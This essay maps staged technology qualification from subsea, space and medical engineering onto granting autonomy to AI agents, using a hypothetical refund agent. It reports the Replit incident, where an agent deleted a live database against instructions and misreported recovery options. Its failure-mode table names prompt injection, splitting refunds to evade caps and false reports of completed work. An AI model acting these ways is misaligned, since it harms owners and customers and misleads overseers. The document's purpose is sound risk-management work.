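# Staged qualification of new technology as a model for granting AI agents autonomy

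## What staged qualification is and how it maps onto AI agents

Staged qualification introduces new technology into service in steps, and the next step begins only if the evidence from the current one supports it. Subsea, space and medical-device engineers all work this way, though the number and names of the steps differ between fields. A new subsea valve, for example, starts as a drawing, then is built as a laboratory model, tested in a pressure chamber and installed on the seabed. The industry calls it proven only after it has run there for years.

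AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is, roughly, a program built on an AI model that takes actions such as sending messages, editing files or paying out money. Whoever deploys one has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning how much it may do without a person first approving or checking its actions. Engineering practice suggests three stages. The agent first works in a sandbox, a test environment where its actions have no real effects. Under limited autonomy, it does real work, with caps on the kind, size or number of its actions and close human review. Under broad autonomy, it works across a wide range of tasks while people check samples or exceptions.

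### Certification and qualification

Most certification compares a product with a written standard, and writing one usually takes experience with earlier products of the same kind. When the certification company Det Norske Veritas (DNV) introduced a procedure for new offshore equipment, the Norwegian engineering weekly Teknisk Ukeblad wrote that conventional certification assumes a familiar technology and that standards only partly cover innovations. As petroleum extraction moved deeper, suppliers could no longer rely on the standards they knew.

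Qualification fills that gap. It means producing evidence that a technology not fully covered by existing standards will work within stated limits, with a stated level of confidence. DNV's *Technology Qualification*, a flyer from 2021, gives nearly this definition, and Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Notes for Technology Qualification* include the same conditions on limits and confidence. The evidence for a qualified valve, for example, covers only a certain depth, temperature and service life. Confidence is never total, so someone has to decide how much is enough.

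DNV's flyer gives two reasons why a standard may not apply to a product: it may function differently from existing products, or it may operate in an unknown service context. The second reason means that a familiar product in an unfamiliar setting also needs qualifying. The 2013 edition of the procedure, DNV GL's *Technology Qualification*, adds the condition that the technology's failure would endanger life, property, the environment or money. According to the company's service page, *Technology qualification*, qualification complements ordinary certification, and more than 120 technologies have gone through it, from downhole safety valves to tidal energy systems. The procedure identifies how a technology can fail, then uses those failure modes to determine which tests it needs.

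Strutt and Wells (2014), in *Recommended Practice for Reliability, Technical Risk, and Integrity Management*, describe equipment failures that cut subsea production badly through the 1990s and early 2000s. Many came early in a field's life and involved more than one component. Strutt and Wells trace such failures to management that did not identify, assess or control its risks. They add that no single company could fix this, because a supplier with many customers would not rebuild its practices for one or two of them. These problems led the American Petroleum Institute (API) to write its guidance for subsea equipment, API RP 17N, first published in 2009.

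### What a readiness level measures

Moving a technology through stages requires a shared measure of how far it has been proven. The usual measure is a number called the technology readiness level (TRL). According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first scale in 1974. Its seven levels were not formally defined until 1989, and NASA adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s. *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) reports that the scale was meant to get researchers, research managers and flight program managers to agree on how mature a technology was. The nine-level scale, which Mankins (1995) set out for NASA in *Technology Readiness Levels*, extends the original beyond a prototype working in space to a finished system that passes its qualification tests and then flies real missions.

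Each level requires a more realistic demonstration than the last. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, divides this realism into three parts in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020): how closely the technology being tested resembles the final product, how far it is integrated with the rest of the system, and how closely the test environment resembles that of real use. An appendix to NASA's engineering handbook, *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, calls a readiness level a description of performance history. To assign one, an assessor asks what the technology has demonstrated and under what conditions. A level therefore records past performance and only indirectly predicts future performance, and the Accountability Office warns that readiness assessments do not eliminate technology risk.

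In Mankins's examples, a new control algorithm reaches level 4 when it runs on a partly simulated bench set-up with simulated vehicle inputs. A new solar-cell material reaches level 5 when engineers build it into an actual array and test that in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight. A radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets cannot reach level 6 on the ground, because whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together, and only space provides all three. The "relevant environment" in the definitions therefore means the conditions that determine whether the technology works, however inconvenient they are to test in.

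Under NASA's rules, a system takes the level of its least ready part, so one part at level 2 puts the whole system at level 2. If the parts have each reached a high level but have never run together, the unit they form has a lower level than theirs. A proven system also drops to level 5 when it moves to a different environment or design, at least until someone shows that the new conditions are close to the old ones.

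The numbers are less exact than they look. Bakke and Haskins point out that the scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks the levels without fixing the distance between them, so the step from 6 to 7 may cost far more than the step from 3 to 4. They also describe a 2009 survey in which technology developers and program managers were given the same data and produced ratings three levels apart. Part of the disagreement was over the relevant environment. Developers tended to think testing in real surroundings was too costly, while managers thought simulations weren't realistic enough. The same disagreement could easily arise over testing AI agents in a sandbox.

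### The scales side by side

The American Petroleum Institute's subsea scale runs from 0 to 7. Pipeline Research Council International's *Technology Readiness Levels* (2017) matches it row by row with a nine-level scale close to NASA's. Petronas, the Malaysian oil company, uses the same subsea levels in its *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Definition*. For medical devices, *Technology Readiness Levels* (2026), an information sheet from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), assigns the steps of device development to levels 1 to 9. The table puts these scales beside the three rungs for agents.

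| NASA level | Subsea level (API) | Medical device | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic principles known | 0: idea on paper, no analysis or tests | Clinical need and basic mechanism | No agent yet |
| 2: concept for a use | 1: analysis or early experiments support the idea | Design ideas and simulations | Design only |
| 3: proof of concept | 2: physical model works in a laboratory | First prototypes; bench and animal tests | Sandbox |
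| 4: components work in a laboratory | 3: prototype passes function and reliability tests | Refined prototypes; further animal studies | Sandbox |
| 5: components work in a relevant environment | 4: full-scale unit passes tests in real or simulated surroundings | Frozen design; performance criteria | Sandbox |
| 6: prototype works in a relevant environment | 5: unit works with the rest of the system, outside the field | Verification and validation tests; application to the regulator | Sandbox, with test copies of the real tools |
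| 7: prototype works in space | 6: unit runs in the installed system for less than three years | Early feasibility study, later a pivotal study | Limited autonomy |
| 8: finished system passes qualification | 7: unit runs for more than three years with acceptable reliability | Regulator's approval or clearance | Decision to widen autonomy |
| 9: finished system works on real missions | 7, as in the row above | General use with post-market surveillance | Broad autonomy |

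"TRL 7" can mislead if the scale isn't named. At NASA it means a prototype in space, while on the subsea scale it is the top grade. Bakke and Haskins suggest labelling each number with its scale, and compare the danger to mixing up metric and imperial units. The top grades also have different requirements. A subsea unit needs more than three years of operation, a threshold meant to show a low risk of early failure, which was the problem in the 1990s. Mankins, discussing NASA's level 9, is thinking of fixing faults through the first 30 days or so after launch. "Proven" means different amounts of use in different industries, so an owner who calls an agent proven has to say how much use that means.

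The medical column has the most entries at level 7, where SickKids puts all the clinical trials. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations* (2017), divides these trials into four types. A first-in-human study tries the device on people for the first time. An early feasibility study is a limited trial, typically before the design is final. A traditional feasibility study gathers preliminary results on a near-final design to help the maker plan the pivotal study, which collects definitive evidence of safety and effectiveness for a specified use. The FDA expects more uncertainty in the earlier studies and looks for controls against harms that nobody has yet seen. In later studies it focuses on the most probable risks. Level 7 is where an agent first deals with real customers, and the other two scales offer less guidance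 there.

SickKids also has a version for clinical software, which is more like an AI agent than a valve is. Developers first try the algorithm on past or synthetic data, then validate it on external or newly collected data, then run pilot studies, and only then conduct a pivotal clinical validation. Software therefore already goes through the same kind of staged qualification as devices, except that its last level includes updating the models and algorithms once they are in use, whereas device makers freeze the design at level 5.

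### What counts as the agent

Before anyone can qualify an agent, they have to define its boundaries, and the way people use the term does not help much. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. Lassiter and Bent note that a program that calls one tool and a program that pursues a goal over many steps may both be called agents, although they need different tests.

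For qualification, it is useful to define an AI agent as a model together with the instructions, tools, permissions and memory with which it acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, builds on a similar definition, in which an agent is a compound software system that includes one or more AI models, operates in an environment and acts on it. NASA's rules on assembled systems also support this definition. A language model and a payment system may each have an excellent record, but the combination has no record until somebody has run them together.

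Consider a hypothetical retailer whose AI agent reads customers' messages and orders, and pays refunds. In limited use, the agent handles 200 refunds a day of up to $50 each. In broad use, it handles 5,000 a day of up to $500 each.

### Autonomy is a different axis

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces scales of autonomy to a ten-level scale that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea machines. That scale's successors include the levels of driving automation for cars. All of these scales grade how work is divided between person and machine, regardless of the machine's record, so they are not readiness scales.

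For AI agents, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any point.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads, and asks for expertise and preferences along the way.
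- At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, lacks a password, say, or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- At level 5 the user is an observer, with activity logs to read and an emergency off-switch.

The levels need one adjustment for the refund agent. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. Because a customer's approval of their own refund is no safeguard, the agent's level should depend on the roles of the retailer's staff instead.

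The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do and from where it operates. A capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, while a weaker one can run alone if its task is simple and well scoped. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the reach of an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator may run unsupervised, while one with access to the whole web may constantly stop to ask the user. The authorization scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines an agent's level of autonomy independently of the actions it has permission to take part in. Its level A3 covers any agent that acts alone within a "bounded authority envelope", so if the refund agent already pays without prior approval, raising its cap from $50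 to $500 leaves it at A3.

I think the separation holds as a point about design, though the essay blurs it when it turns to measurement.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adding user involvement until its success rate passes a threshold. A stronger model therefore gets a higher level even if the design around it stays the same. They acknowledge that capability and environment influence autonomy, but an agent's owner can still choose how much to let it do alone.

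Readiness concerns what an agent has shown and under what conditions, while autonomy concerns what its owner lets it do without asking. Either can be high while the other is low. A refund agent with two years of clean results may still need a clerk to approve every payment, because errors are expensive or because the retailer wants a named person to answer for each one. An agent that a developer finished this morning can have full payment rights by the afternoon, since granting them only takes a changed setting. With subsea hardware, the physical work of building the unit at full scale and lowering it to the seabed enforces part of the sequence, but little besides the owner's discipline keeps an agent's stages in order.

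The two axes need not rise together, even when everything goes well. Feng and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous agent may be justified in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. The refund agent could therefore run at level 5 in the sandbox from its first day, drop to level 4 when it starts handling real customers and money, and return to level 5 later. The three rungs reflect how much harm the agent could do before a person notices, which depends on its surroundings and caps as much as on its level of autonomy.

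All of this rests on an analogy whose fit needs testing at every stage. Bakke and Haskins collect several limitations of readiness levels, including that they leave out capability, cope badly with the complexity of intelligent systems, and help little with systems that keep evolving. They report that Google found the scale unsuited to its operations but kept using it because it had nothing better. The subsea scale's top grade illustrates a likely problem with applying the analogy to agents. The grade depends on the unit being the same, in every respect that matters, after three years on the seabed, but an agent's owner may have replaced the model several times in that period.

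## Defining the task and environment, and finding how the agent can fail

Qualifying an agent starts with its owner writing down what it is for, where it will work and how it could go wrong. This has to happen before any testing, because the answers determine which tests are worth running. DNV's procedure, RP-A203, arranges this work as a loop. Hans Axel Bratfos of DNV told Teknisk Ukeblad that the procedure was general enough for many fields, and none of its steps is specific to offshore hardware.

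### The loop

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Qualification of new technology and barrier elements for use in P&A* (2022), a guide for companies that seal disused wells, describes the steps in words:

1. In the qualification basis, engineers describe the technology, its functions and its intended use, and set the targets it has to meet.
2. In the technology assessment, they grade how new each part is, so that effort goes where the uncertainty is greatest.
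3. In the threat assessment, they identify failure modes and the risk that each one carries.
4. In the qualification plan, they choose activities that address those risks.
5. They carry out the plan and collect evidence from experience, calculations and tests.
6. In the performance assessment, they compare the evidence with the targets from the first step.

If the technology misses a target, the engineers modify it and repeat the loop. They can also change what they claim for it. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for deciding how to deploy AI agents, gives the options after a failed test as redesign, stronger controls, a narrower scope or no deployment. A refund agent that keeps misjudging claims about electronics could have electronics removed from its task and still qualify for clothing. If the technology meets its targets, it moves to the next readiness level under the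 Norwegian guide. The retailer would therefore complete the loop once before the agent pays its first real $50 refund, and again before raising the cap to $500.

The retailer sets two targets in the qualification basis. At most 0.5% of refunds may be wrong, and at most 1 in 100,000 may involve a serious failure, such as paying a fraudster through a manipulated message. At 5,000 refunds a day, an agent exactly on target would pay 25 wrong refunds daily and have a serious failure every 20 days on average. If that alarms the retailer, it should tighten the targets now, because changing them after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of the sixth step.

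"Wrong" also needs a definition. If it covers only refunds that the agent should not have paid, the agent can reach the target by refusing every doubtful claim, and some honest customers won't get refunds they are owed. To prevent this, the retailer can require the agent to either pay each claim or pass it to a clerk, and track how many claims it passes on.

The basis should record why the job needs an agent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, suggests that an agent is likely to suit a job if people can define success without specifying every step. Only part of the work of handling refunds meets this test. A web form with fixed rules could settle a claim for an unopened item returned within 30 days. The agent is worth its risks for claims that fixed rules can't settle, such as a customer's long description of a kettle that works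 but smells odd.

### Grading what is new

Most of an agent's parts will have been used elsewhere, but they still need to be qualified for their new use. A note in DNVGL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2011) treats proven technology in a new environment as new technology, and adds that proven components assembled in a novel way may form a new system. This is because a record of trouble-free service covers only the conditions in which the technology was used. For example, if a model has spent two years only answering customers' questions, its service record does not cover making payments to them.

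To turn this rule into a plan, engineers grade each part on two scales, the technology itself and the area of application. IEC's *Marine energy* (2020), a specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission for machines that draw power from waves and tides, combines them in a grid:

| Area of application | Validated technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
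| Known | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| New | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |

Class 1 has no new technical uncertainties, while class 4 has "demanding new technical risks". Under the IEC's definitions, validated technology has a documented record in a defined environment and known, controlled failure modes, while the failure modes of unproven technology are unknown or barely understood. The area of application includes operating parameters as well as surroundings, so a large increase in refund size or daily volume can make an agent's familiar task count as new.

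The refund agent's parts fall into all four classes of the grid. Its order database is class 1, since the agent only looks things up in it, as clerks always have. The payment system is just as well proven, but it is class 2 because a model will now trigger the refunds that clerks have always triggered. The model is class 3 because it has some field history, but mostly in other work. The instructions and connecting code, which the retailer's developers wrote last month, are class 4.

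*Risk Based Qualification of New Technology* (2020), guidance from the French certification company Bureau Veritas, uses a similar grid to rate parts from 0 to 3 and sets the amount of work for each rating. A part rated 0 usually needs only a check against existing standards. A rating of 1 requires engineering studies, 2 adds tests, and 3 requires a combination of different tests and studies. A system proven on land counts as facing different conditions when used offshore.

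Owners may be tempted to grade too many parts as familiar, because each one saves them money. Aardal, McGeorge and Sødahl (2019), in *Technology qualification of flexible pipes based on learnings from previous failures*, warn against leaving out modifications that look harmless, and advise including a part when in doubt. They want documented track records and reject statements such as "this has been used before". Their advice suits agents well, since a one-line change to an agent's instructions can easily look harmless.

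### Criteria that match the conditions of use

Norwegian law requires part of this discipline. The country's Facilities Regulations, which the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association quotes, require companies that use new technology to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using it. The criteria must be "representative for the relevant conditions of use". Havtil's *Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, a rule from the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, has the same wording, and under its guidance, known products used in a new way count as new technology. According to the guidance for both, companies can comply by following DNV's procedure.

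Many convenient tests are not representative. If the retailer's staff write the test messages, they will probably be polite and complete, and most will contain an order number. Real customers leave the number out, complain about two orders at once, attach a blurry photograph and sometimes lie. A target of 0.5% means little unless the retailer specifies the mix of messages it applies to.

Medical regulation similarly relies on a device's intended use, the maker's account of what the device is for and which patients it suits. The FDA judges safety and effectiveness for that use, so evidence that a monitor works in adults doesn't by itself support selling it for newborns. But intended use limits the maker's claims far more than it limits doctors, who in the United States may lawfully use an approved device in ways the maker never tested. An agent's owner can enforce the tested limits more strictly,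 because software can block actions outside them.

### Writing the operating envelope

An agent's intended use is defined by its operating envelope, the written limits on tasks, tools, data, sums, users and duration within which someone has authorised it to act. The envelope that Cuneo and colleagues propose lists permitted and prohibited actions and any approvals they need. It names the accounts, data, tools and counterparties involved, and sets limits, an end date, and conditions for escalating a case or revoking the agent's authority. They also summarise an agent's independence on a five-level scale, from 0 for one that only retrieves information to 4 for one that coordinates broad tasks under supervision, but the envelope determines what the agent may do.

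They separate three conditions for deployment that are easy to confuse. The company must have shown that its technology can support the envelope, it must have permission under law, contract and its own policy, and an accountable person must accept the remaining risk. Meeting one condition does not satisfy the other two. For example, an agent could pass every test and still lack permission to read the customer records it needs.

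The World Economic Forum's equivalent is an authorisation profile with seven sections on identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, evaluation evidence, monitoring, and sign-offs. The most useful section is the one on authority, where the owner classifies every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. The owner also keeps a register of consequential events, meaning those with a significant legal, financial, safety or similar impact. Each entry records why the action matters, whether it is reversible, what check must come before it, who approves it and where to escalate problems.

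Both schemes are sensible forms to fill in, but there is little evidence yet that filling them in prevents failures. Cuneo and colleagues demonstrate theirs on a fictional bank and state that nobody has validated it empirically. The Forum built its profile from workshops and interviews and expects to revise it.

For the refund agent, a combined version might look like this:

| Element | Refund agent |
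|---|---|
| Task | Settle refund claims from the retailer's own customers |
| Permitted | Read the customer's message and order; pay a refund within the caps; write to the customer about the claim |
| Conditional on a clerk's approval | A second refund on one order; a refund to a payment method other than the original |
| Prohibited | Refusing a claim for good; changing customer details; offering compensation beyond the price paid |
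| Data | Orders of the customer who has logged in, and no one else's |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund payment, customer messages |
| Caps in limited use | $50 a refund, 200 refunds a day |
| Caps in broad use | $500 a refund, 5,000 refunds a day |
| Duration | A fixed end date, after which the right to pay lapses |
| Escalation | To a clerk when the order and the message conflict; to the fraud team when a message contains instructions to the agent |
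| Revocation | Any duty manager can switch off payments at once |

The caps let the agent pay out at most $10,000 a day in limited use (200 times $50) and $2.5 million a day in broad use (5,000 times $500), which is 250 times as much. The agent's level of independence stays at 3 on Cuneo and colleagues' scale throughout.

Writing a limit down doesn't enforce it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding platform Replit's agent and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

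Lemkin's freeze existed only as text that the model read, while the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. The repair enforced the limit in the system instead of stating it only in the conversation. Cuneo and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, serious prohibitions be enforced in a way that doesn't depend on how the agent interprets them. The Forum's profile similarly rules out relying on AI oversight alone for any critical boundary. The refund agent's $50 cap should therefore be enforced by the payment service, which can reject a $51 payment whatever the agent has concluded. The agent's instructions can repeat the cap, but the retailer shouldn't count that as a control.

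### Finding and ranking failure modes

The standard tool for threat assessment is failure modes, effects and criticality analysis. Engineers divide a system into subsystems and components, ask how each could fail, and trace the causes and effects. They then rank the failures by probability and severity. *Marine Energy Technology Development Risk Management Framework* (Snowberg, Philip and Weber, 2024) requires this analysis from readiness level 4 for open-water projects funded by the US Department of Energy's water power office. At that level a component is still in the laboratory, so the analysis comes early enough to change the design.

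Going part by part has the known weakness that gradual changes such as ageing and creep are hard to capture in a list of component failures, because they don't amount to the failure of any component. Aardal and colleagues illustrate this with flexible risers, the pipes that carry oil and gas from the seabed up to floating platforms. In some of these pipes, the innermost steel layer, called the carcass, tore loose. The plastic around it had shrunk as it aged, and another layer had slowly crept into the surrounding armour, so together they no longer held the carcass in place. The critical moment was a pressure test on a cold pipe.

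Aardal and colleagues start with the component analysis and add a second one based on scenarios. Specialists from several disciplines meet, "follow the loads" through manufacture, installation and operation, and look for sequences of events that end in failure. The retailer's staff could trace payments in the same way. Suppose the agent orders a refund and the payment goes through, but the confirmation arrives late, so the agent sees an error and tries again. The customer gets paid twice. The payment service carried out two valid orders and the agent responded reasonably to an error message, so an analysis of either one alone could easily miss the problem.

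The table below combines both approaches for the refund agent.

| Failure mode | Cause | Consequence | Detection | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a claim that doesn't qualify | Agent misreads the policy or a vague message | Loss up to the cap | Clerks recheck a sample against order records | Past claims on which experienced clerks have agreed the right answer |
| Pays a fraudster who plants instructions in a message | Model receives the customer's text and the retailer's instructions as one input | Serious failure, which the fraudster can repeat and share | Alerts on unusual payees and on clusters of similar messages | Specialists attack the complete agent, connected to a test payment service |
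| Pays twice | Confirmation arrives late and the agent retries | Double loss; accounts don't balance | Daily matching of orders with bank records | Testers cut the connection just after a payment goes through |
| Splits a large refund into several small ones | Agent tries to settle a claim that the cap blocks | The cap stops limiting losses | Running total for each order and customer | Claims above the cap, from customers who insist |
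| Reports a refund or a check that never happened | Tool fails, or the agent takes a shortcut | Customer waits; records mislead the clerks | Automatic comparison of the agent's messages with payment and lookup logs | Testers disable a tool and read what the agent writes |
| Reveals another customer's order | Lookup returns the wrong person, or memory carries over between customers | Breach of privacy law | Log of orders opened, compared with who had logged in | Requests for other people's orders, and back-to-back sessions |

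The detection column matters more than its place in the table suggests because, as Cuneo and colleagues point out, an absence of incidents is informative only if the company's monitoring could have revealed them. If nobody compares the agent's messages with the payment log, a year with no recorded false reports doesn't show that the agent made none.

Ranking the failure modes is the least reliable part of the method. IEC's specification places each one in a matrix of probability and consequence, and many companies multiply scores for the two. Suppose the retailer scores both from 1 to 5. Double payment gets 3 for probability and 2 for consequence, for a product of 6. Payment to a fraudster gets 1 and 5, so it ranks lower with 5. Raising the probability of fraud from 1 to 2 would double its score to 10 and put it well ahead. Before testing, nobody can justify choosing 1 over 2, particularly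 when the probability depends on how hard people try to defraud the agent, and they will try harder once it is known to pay out. The scores are also ordinal, like readiness levels, so multiplying them has no clear meaning.

It is safer to sort failures by severity first and use probability only to order those of similar severity. The retailer's targets imply this, since they allow wrong refunds 500 times as often as serious failures. The fraudster then goes to the top of the test plan, followed closely by the privacy breach. Splitting refunds also moves up, because it disables the cap that limits the damage from the other failures.

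In two rows of the table, the split refund and the false report, the agent appears to complete its task by breaking the rules. Some models may do this more readily than others. If a retailer ranks its agent's failure modes using one model and then switches to a cheaper one, the ranking may not apply to the new agent, which is one reason to requalify after such a change.

### Readiness of the parts and readiness of the whole

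The double payment arises from the interaction between two parts that both work, and readiness levels are poor at showing such risks. In *Technology readiness levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 challenges in using the scale, several of which concern integration. Organisations usually assess each component separately, but a BP technology manager with 18 years in the industry blamed many of the big mistakes he had seen on "poor interface management". An engineer at Alstom, which builds power systems, said that a technology isn't ready at all until it integrates with what surrounds it.

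NASA's rule that a system takes the readiness level of its least ready part is only somewhat useful. The least ready part may be easy to fix, and the rule doesn't detect when two mature parts don't fit together. A BP engineering manager described a blowout preventer, the safety device that seals a well, in which new valves at level 3 brought the whole assembly down to level 3 and alarmed management. A session in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to level 5 with little effort.

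Readiness levels are still informative about a system's parts, and the dispute is over what to add for the connections between them. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes, in which those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. The others averaged 32% growth in development cost and 20 months of delay.

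One answer came from the systems engineer Brian Sauser and his colleagues, who proposed an integration readiness level, from 1 to 9, for each connection between two components. They combine it with the components' own levels into a system readiness level between 0 and 1. In the usual calculation, engineers divide every level by 9, so that 1 means fully proven. Each component *i* then gets the score

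s*ᵢ* = (1/m*ᵢ*) × Σ*ⱼ* (c*ᵢⱼ* × t*ⱼ*)

where t*ⱼ* is the readiness of component *j*, c*ᵢⱼ* is the readiness of the connection between *i* and *j*, and m*ᵢ* is the number of terms in the sum. A component's connection to itself counts as 1. The system's level is the average of the component scores.

Suppose a model and a payment system are both at level 9, but their connection is at level 1 because nobody has run them together. Each component scores (1 + 0.11) / 2, or 0.56, and so does the system. If the order database is added, also at level 9 and with a fully proven connection to the model, the database scores 1, the model 0.70 and the payment system 0.56. The average rises to 0.75, which makes the system look much readier even though the connection that moves the money is still untested.

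Critics have objected to this kind of averaging and to treating a component's readiness as independent of its connections. Systems engineers at John Deere tried the calculation on one of their projects and abandoned it. A NASA technologist told Olechowski and colleagues that everybody wants a system-level measure but nobody has produced a useful one.

Bureau Veritas offers a cruder correction that works better in this example. Its guidance lowers a technology's readiness level according to its least mature connection, and the lowest grade of integration cuts the level in half. The untested payment connection would lower the refund agent's parts from 9 to 4.5, and adding a reliable database would not change that score. The halving is arbitrary, but it errs toward caution. For an agent with three tools, the retailer may not need a formula. It can test each of the three connections, then test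 the sequences that use more than one. The World Economic Forum's playbook supports this focus on connections, since it links many real-world failures to integration, workflow design and loosely defined authority.

### How complete the list can be

Everything after the threat assessment depends on the list of failure modes. According to DNV (2019), the procedure aims to ensure that the failure modes and qualification activities are "relevant and complete". Completeness has been difficult to achieve with hardware. Aardal and colleagues reviewed unexpected problems with flexible risers after the industry had produced more than 3,000 of them. They trace the most severe consequences to failure mechanisms that engineers had overlooked when they introduced new technology, and conclude that some residual risk will always remain.

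A general-purpose agent is harder to analyse than a pipe, partly because engineers derive failure modes from functions. A valve must open, close and hold pressure, so it can fail to do any of these. An agent that does whatever its user asks has no such list of functions. If it can also browse the web and run its own code, nobody can list all its possible actions, let alone the ways they might go wrong. Published lists of agent failures don't solve this. The Forum names prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the agent reads), excessive authority, data leaks through tools, unsafe execution, goal drift and deceptive behaviour as a baseline to build on, but each of these is a family of failures that could take many forms.

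The envelope makes it easier to find how the agent can fail. The refund agent may run on a general-purpose model, but it can only look up an order, pay a refund, write to a customer or call a clerk. A payment can go to the wrong person, be for the wrong amount, happen twice, lack a valid claim or fail to happen. A careful team could list nearly all of these effects, but not all of their causes, because a model can arrive at a wrong payment in more ways than anyone will think of, including some devised by people who adapt to whatever the retailer blocks. The effects of messages to customers are harder to list, since free text can promise or reveal almost anything.

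The retailer should therefore use the list of known causes to decide what to test, and the list of known effects to decide where to put caps and alarms, which work whatever the cause. For example, a limit on the total paid per order stops a double payment whether it began with a late confirmation, a model error or a customer tricking the agent. If an owner can't list even the effects because the agent's tools allow too many actions, the agent is not ready for a threat assessment, and the owner should remove tools until it is.

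A partial list also helps the retailer judge how much it has missed. Each time something goes wrong in testing or use, staff can check whether the table already has a row for it. If they keep having to add rows, the analysis is still immature, even if the error rate is low. A period without new rows is mild evidence that the table covers the ways the agent can fail, provided that the tests keep changing. The retailer can also add a rule to the envelope that any incident without a row suspends payments until someone has added the row and chosen a test for it.

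## Testing in a sandbox and judging how far the results carry over

Once the retailer has listed the failure modes, it can start testing. A passed test is evidence that the technology will work in real use only to the extent that the test conditions match those of real use, and no test outside real use matches them completely. Subsea engineers therefore run tests in sequence, each with conditions that the previous one lacked. They did this with the gas compressors for Åsgard, a field in the Norwegian Sea.

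### The Åsgard compressors

The Åsgard B platform receives gas through seabed pipelines 50 to 80 kilometres long. When production began to decline, the operator Statoil (now Equinor) decided to boost the flow with compressors on the seabed near the wells, which nobody had done before. In *Extended subsea compressor qualification program proves worth at Asgard*, Kleyhans and de Rougemont (2016) describe the ten-year qualification programme that followed. They wrote for the manufacturer, MAN Diesel & Turbo, so this is an insider's account of a success.

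More than 100 machines of the same type were already running on land, but they handled gas clean enough to sell. Gas straight from a well is wet and can erode and corrode parts that clean gas doesn't damage. The engineers therefore began by checking the metals inside the machine for corrosion and for erosion by droplets, and the non-metallic parts for chemical ageing and for damage from sudden drops in gas pressure. These checks could rule out an unsuitable seal, but they couldn't show whether a machine built from suitable parts would run.

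The team ordered a full-scale compressor with an 8-megawatt motor, the largest available at the time. In 2007 the compressor passed performance, mechanical and leakage tests, which put it at level 2 on the subsea scale of 0 to 7. In early 2008, engineers installed it in a test loop at Statoil's K-lab in Kårstø, on Norway's west coast, aiming to run it for 3,150 hours on wet gas. By late 2009 it had run for 3,250 hours, about four and a half months, with an availability of more than 98%. After the test, the machine's internal materials and components received a certificate, and the compressor moved up only one level, to 3.

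The full-scale machine had run well, but it moved up only one level because it had run on dry land and its motor was well short of the 11.5 megawatts that Åsgard needed. The engineers would have learned nothing about either gap from another 3,000 hours in the loop, so they planned tests with the missing conditions. One simulated a distance of almost 50 kilometres between the motor and the converter that controls its speed. Another sent the full mixture of gas and liquids from a well through the compressor.

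The team also had to qualify the parts that submersion and higher power put at risk, including the larger motor, the metal casing seals, the fittings that carry cables through the casing, and the control system for the magnetic bearings. In 2010 the contractor Aker Solutions ordered four compressors, including a pilot with extra instruments for more tests at Kårstø.

The first compressor went down to 260 metres in June 2015 and began production that September, after three months of commissioning. The second followed in January 2016. COMPRESSORtech2's *Subsea Compressors Reach Field-Proven Status* (2017) reports that both had passed 10,000 operating hours and reached level 7, with availability close to 100% according to MAN. Only operation at Åsgard could show that the whole station worked together on the seabed over many months.

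Still, 10,000 hours is about 14 months, and neither compressor had been in production for two years. The usual definition of level 7 requires more than three years. The record is strong evidence against early failures but weaker evidence about slow ageing of the kind that tore the carcass loose in flexible risers.

The retailer can test its agent in a similar order. Running the model on old claims resembles screening the materials, and connecting it to test copies of the order database and payment service resembles the 2007 bench tests. A long run on a realistic mix of messages corresponds to the K-lab loop and, like the loop, tests only the conditions it includes. If the test payment service always confirms within a second, even a million simulated refunds won't show whether the agent pays twice when a confirmation is late.

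### Relevant environments and margins

A test can leave out some of the conditions of real use. NASA's term "relevant environment" covers only the conditions that stress the new and uncertain features of a design, such as weightlessness for Mankins's droplet radiator. A bracket on the same spacecraft may need testing only under vibration. For the refund agent, the relevant conditions include vague messages, persistent customers, attempted fraud and unreliable tools, but probably not the layout of the retailer's website.

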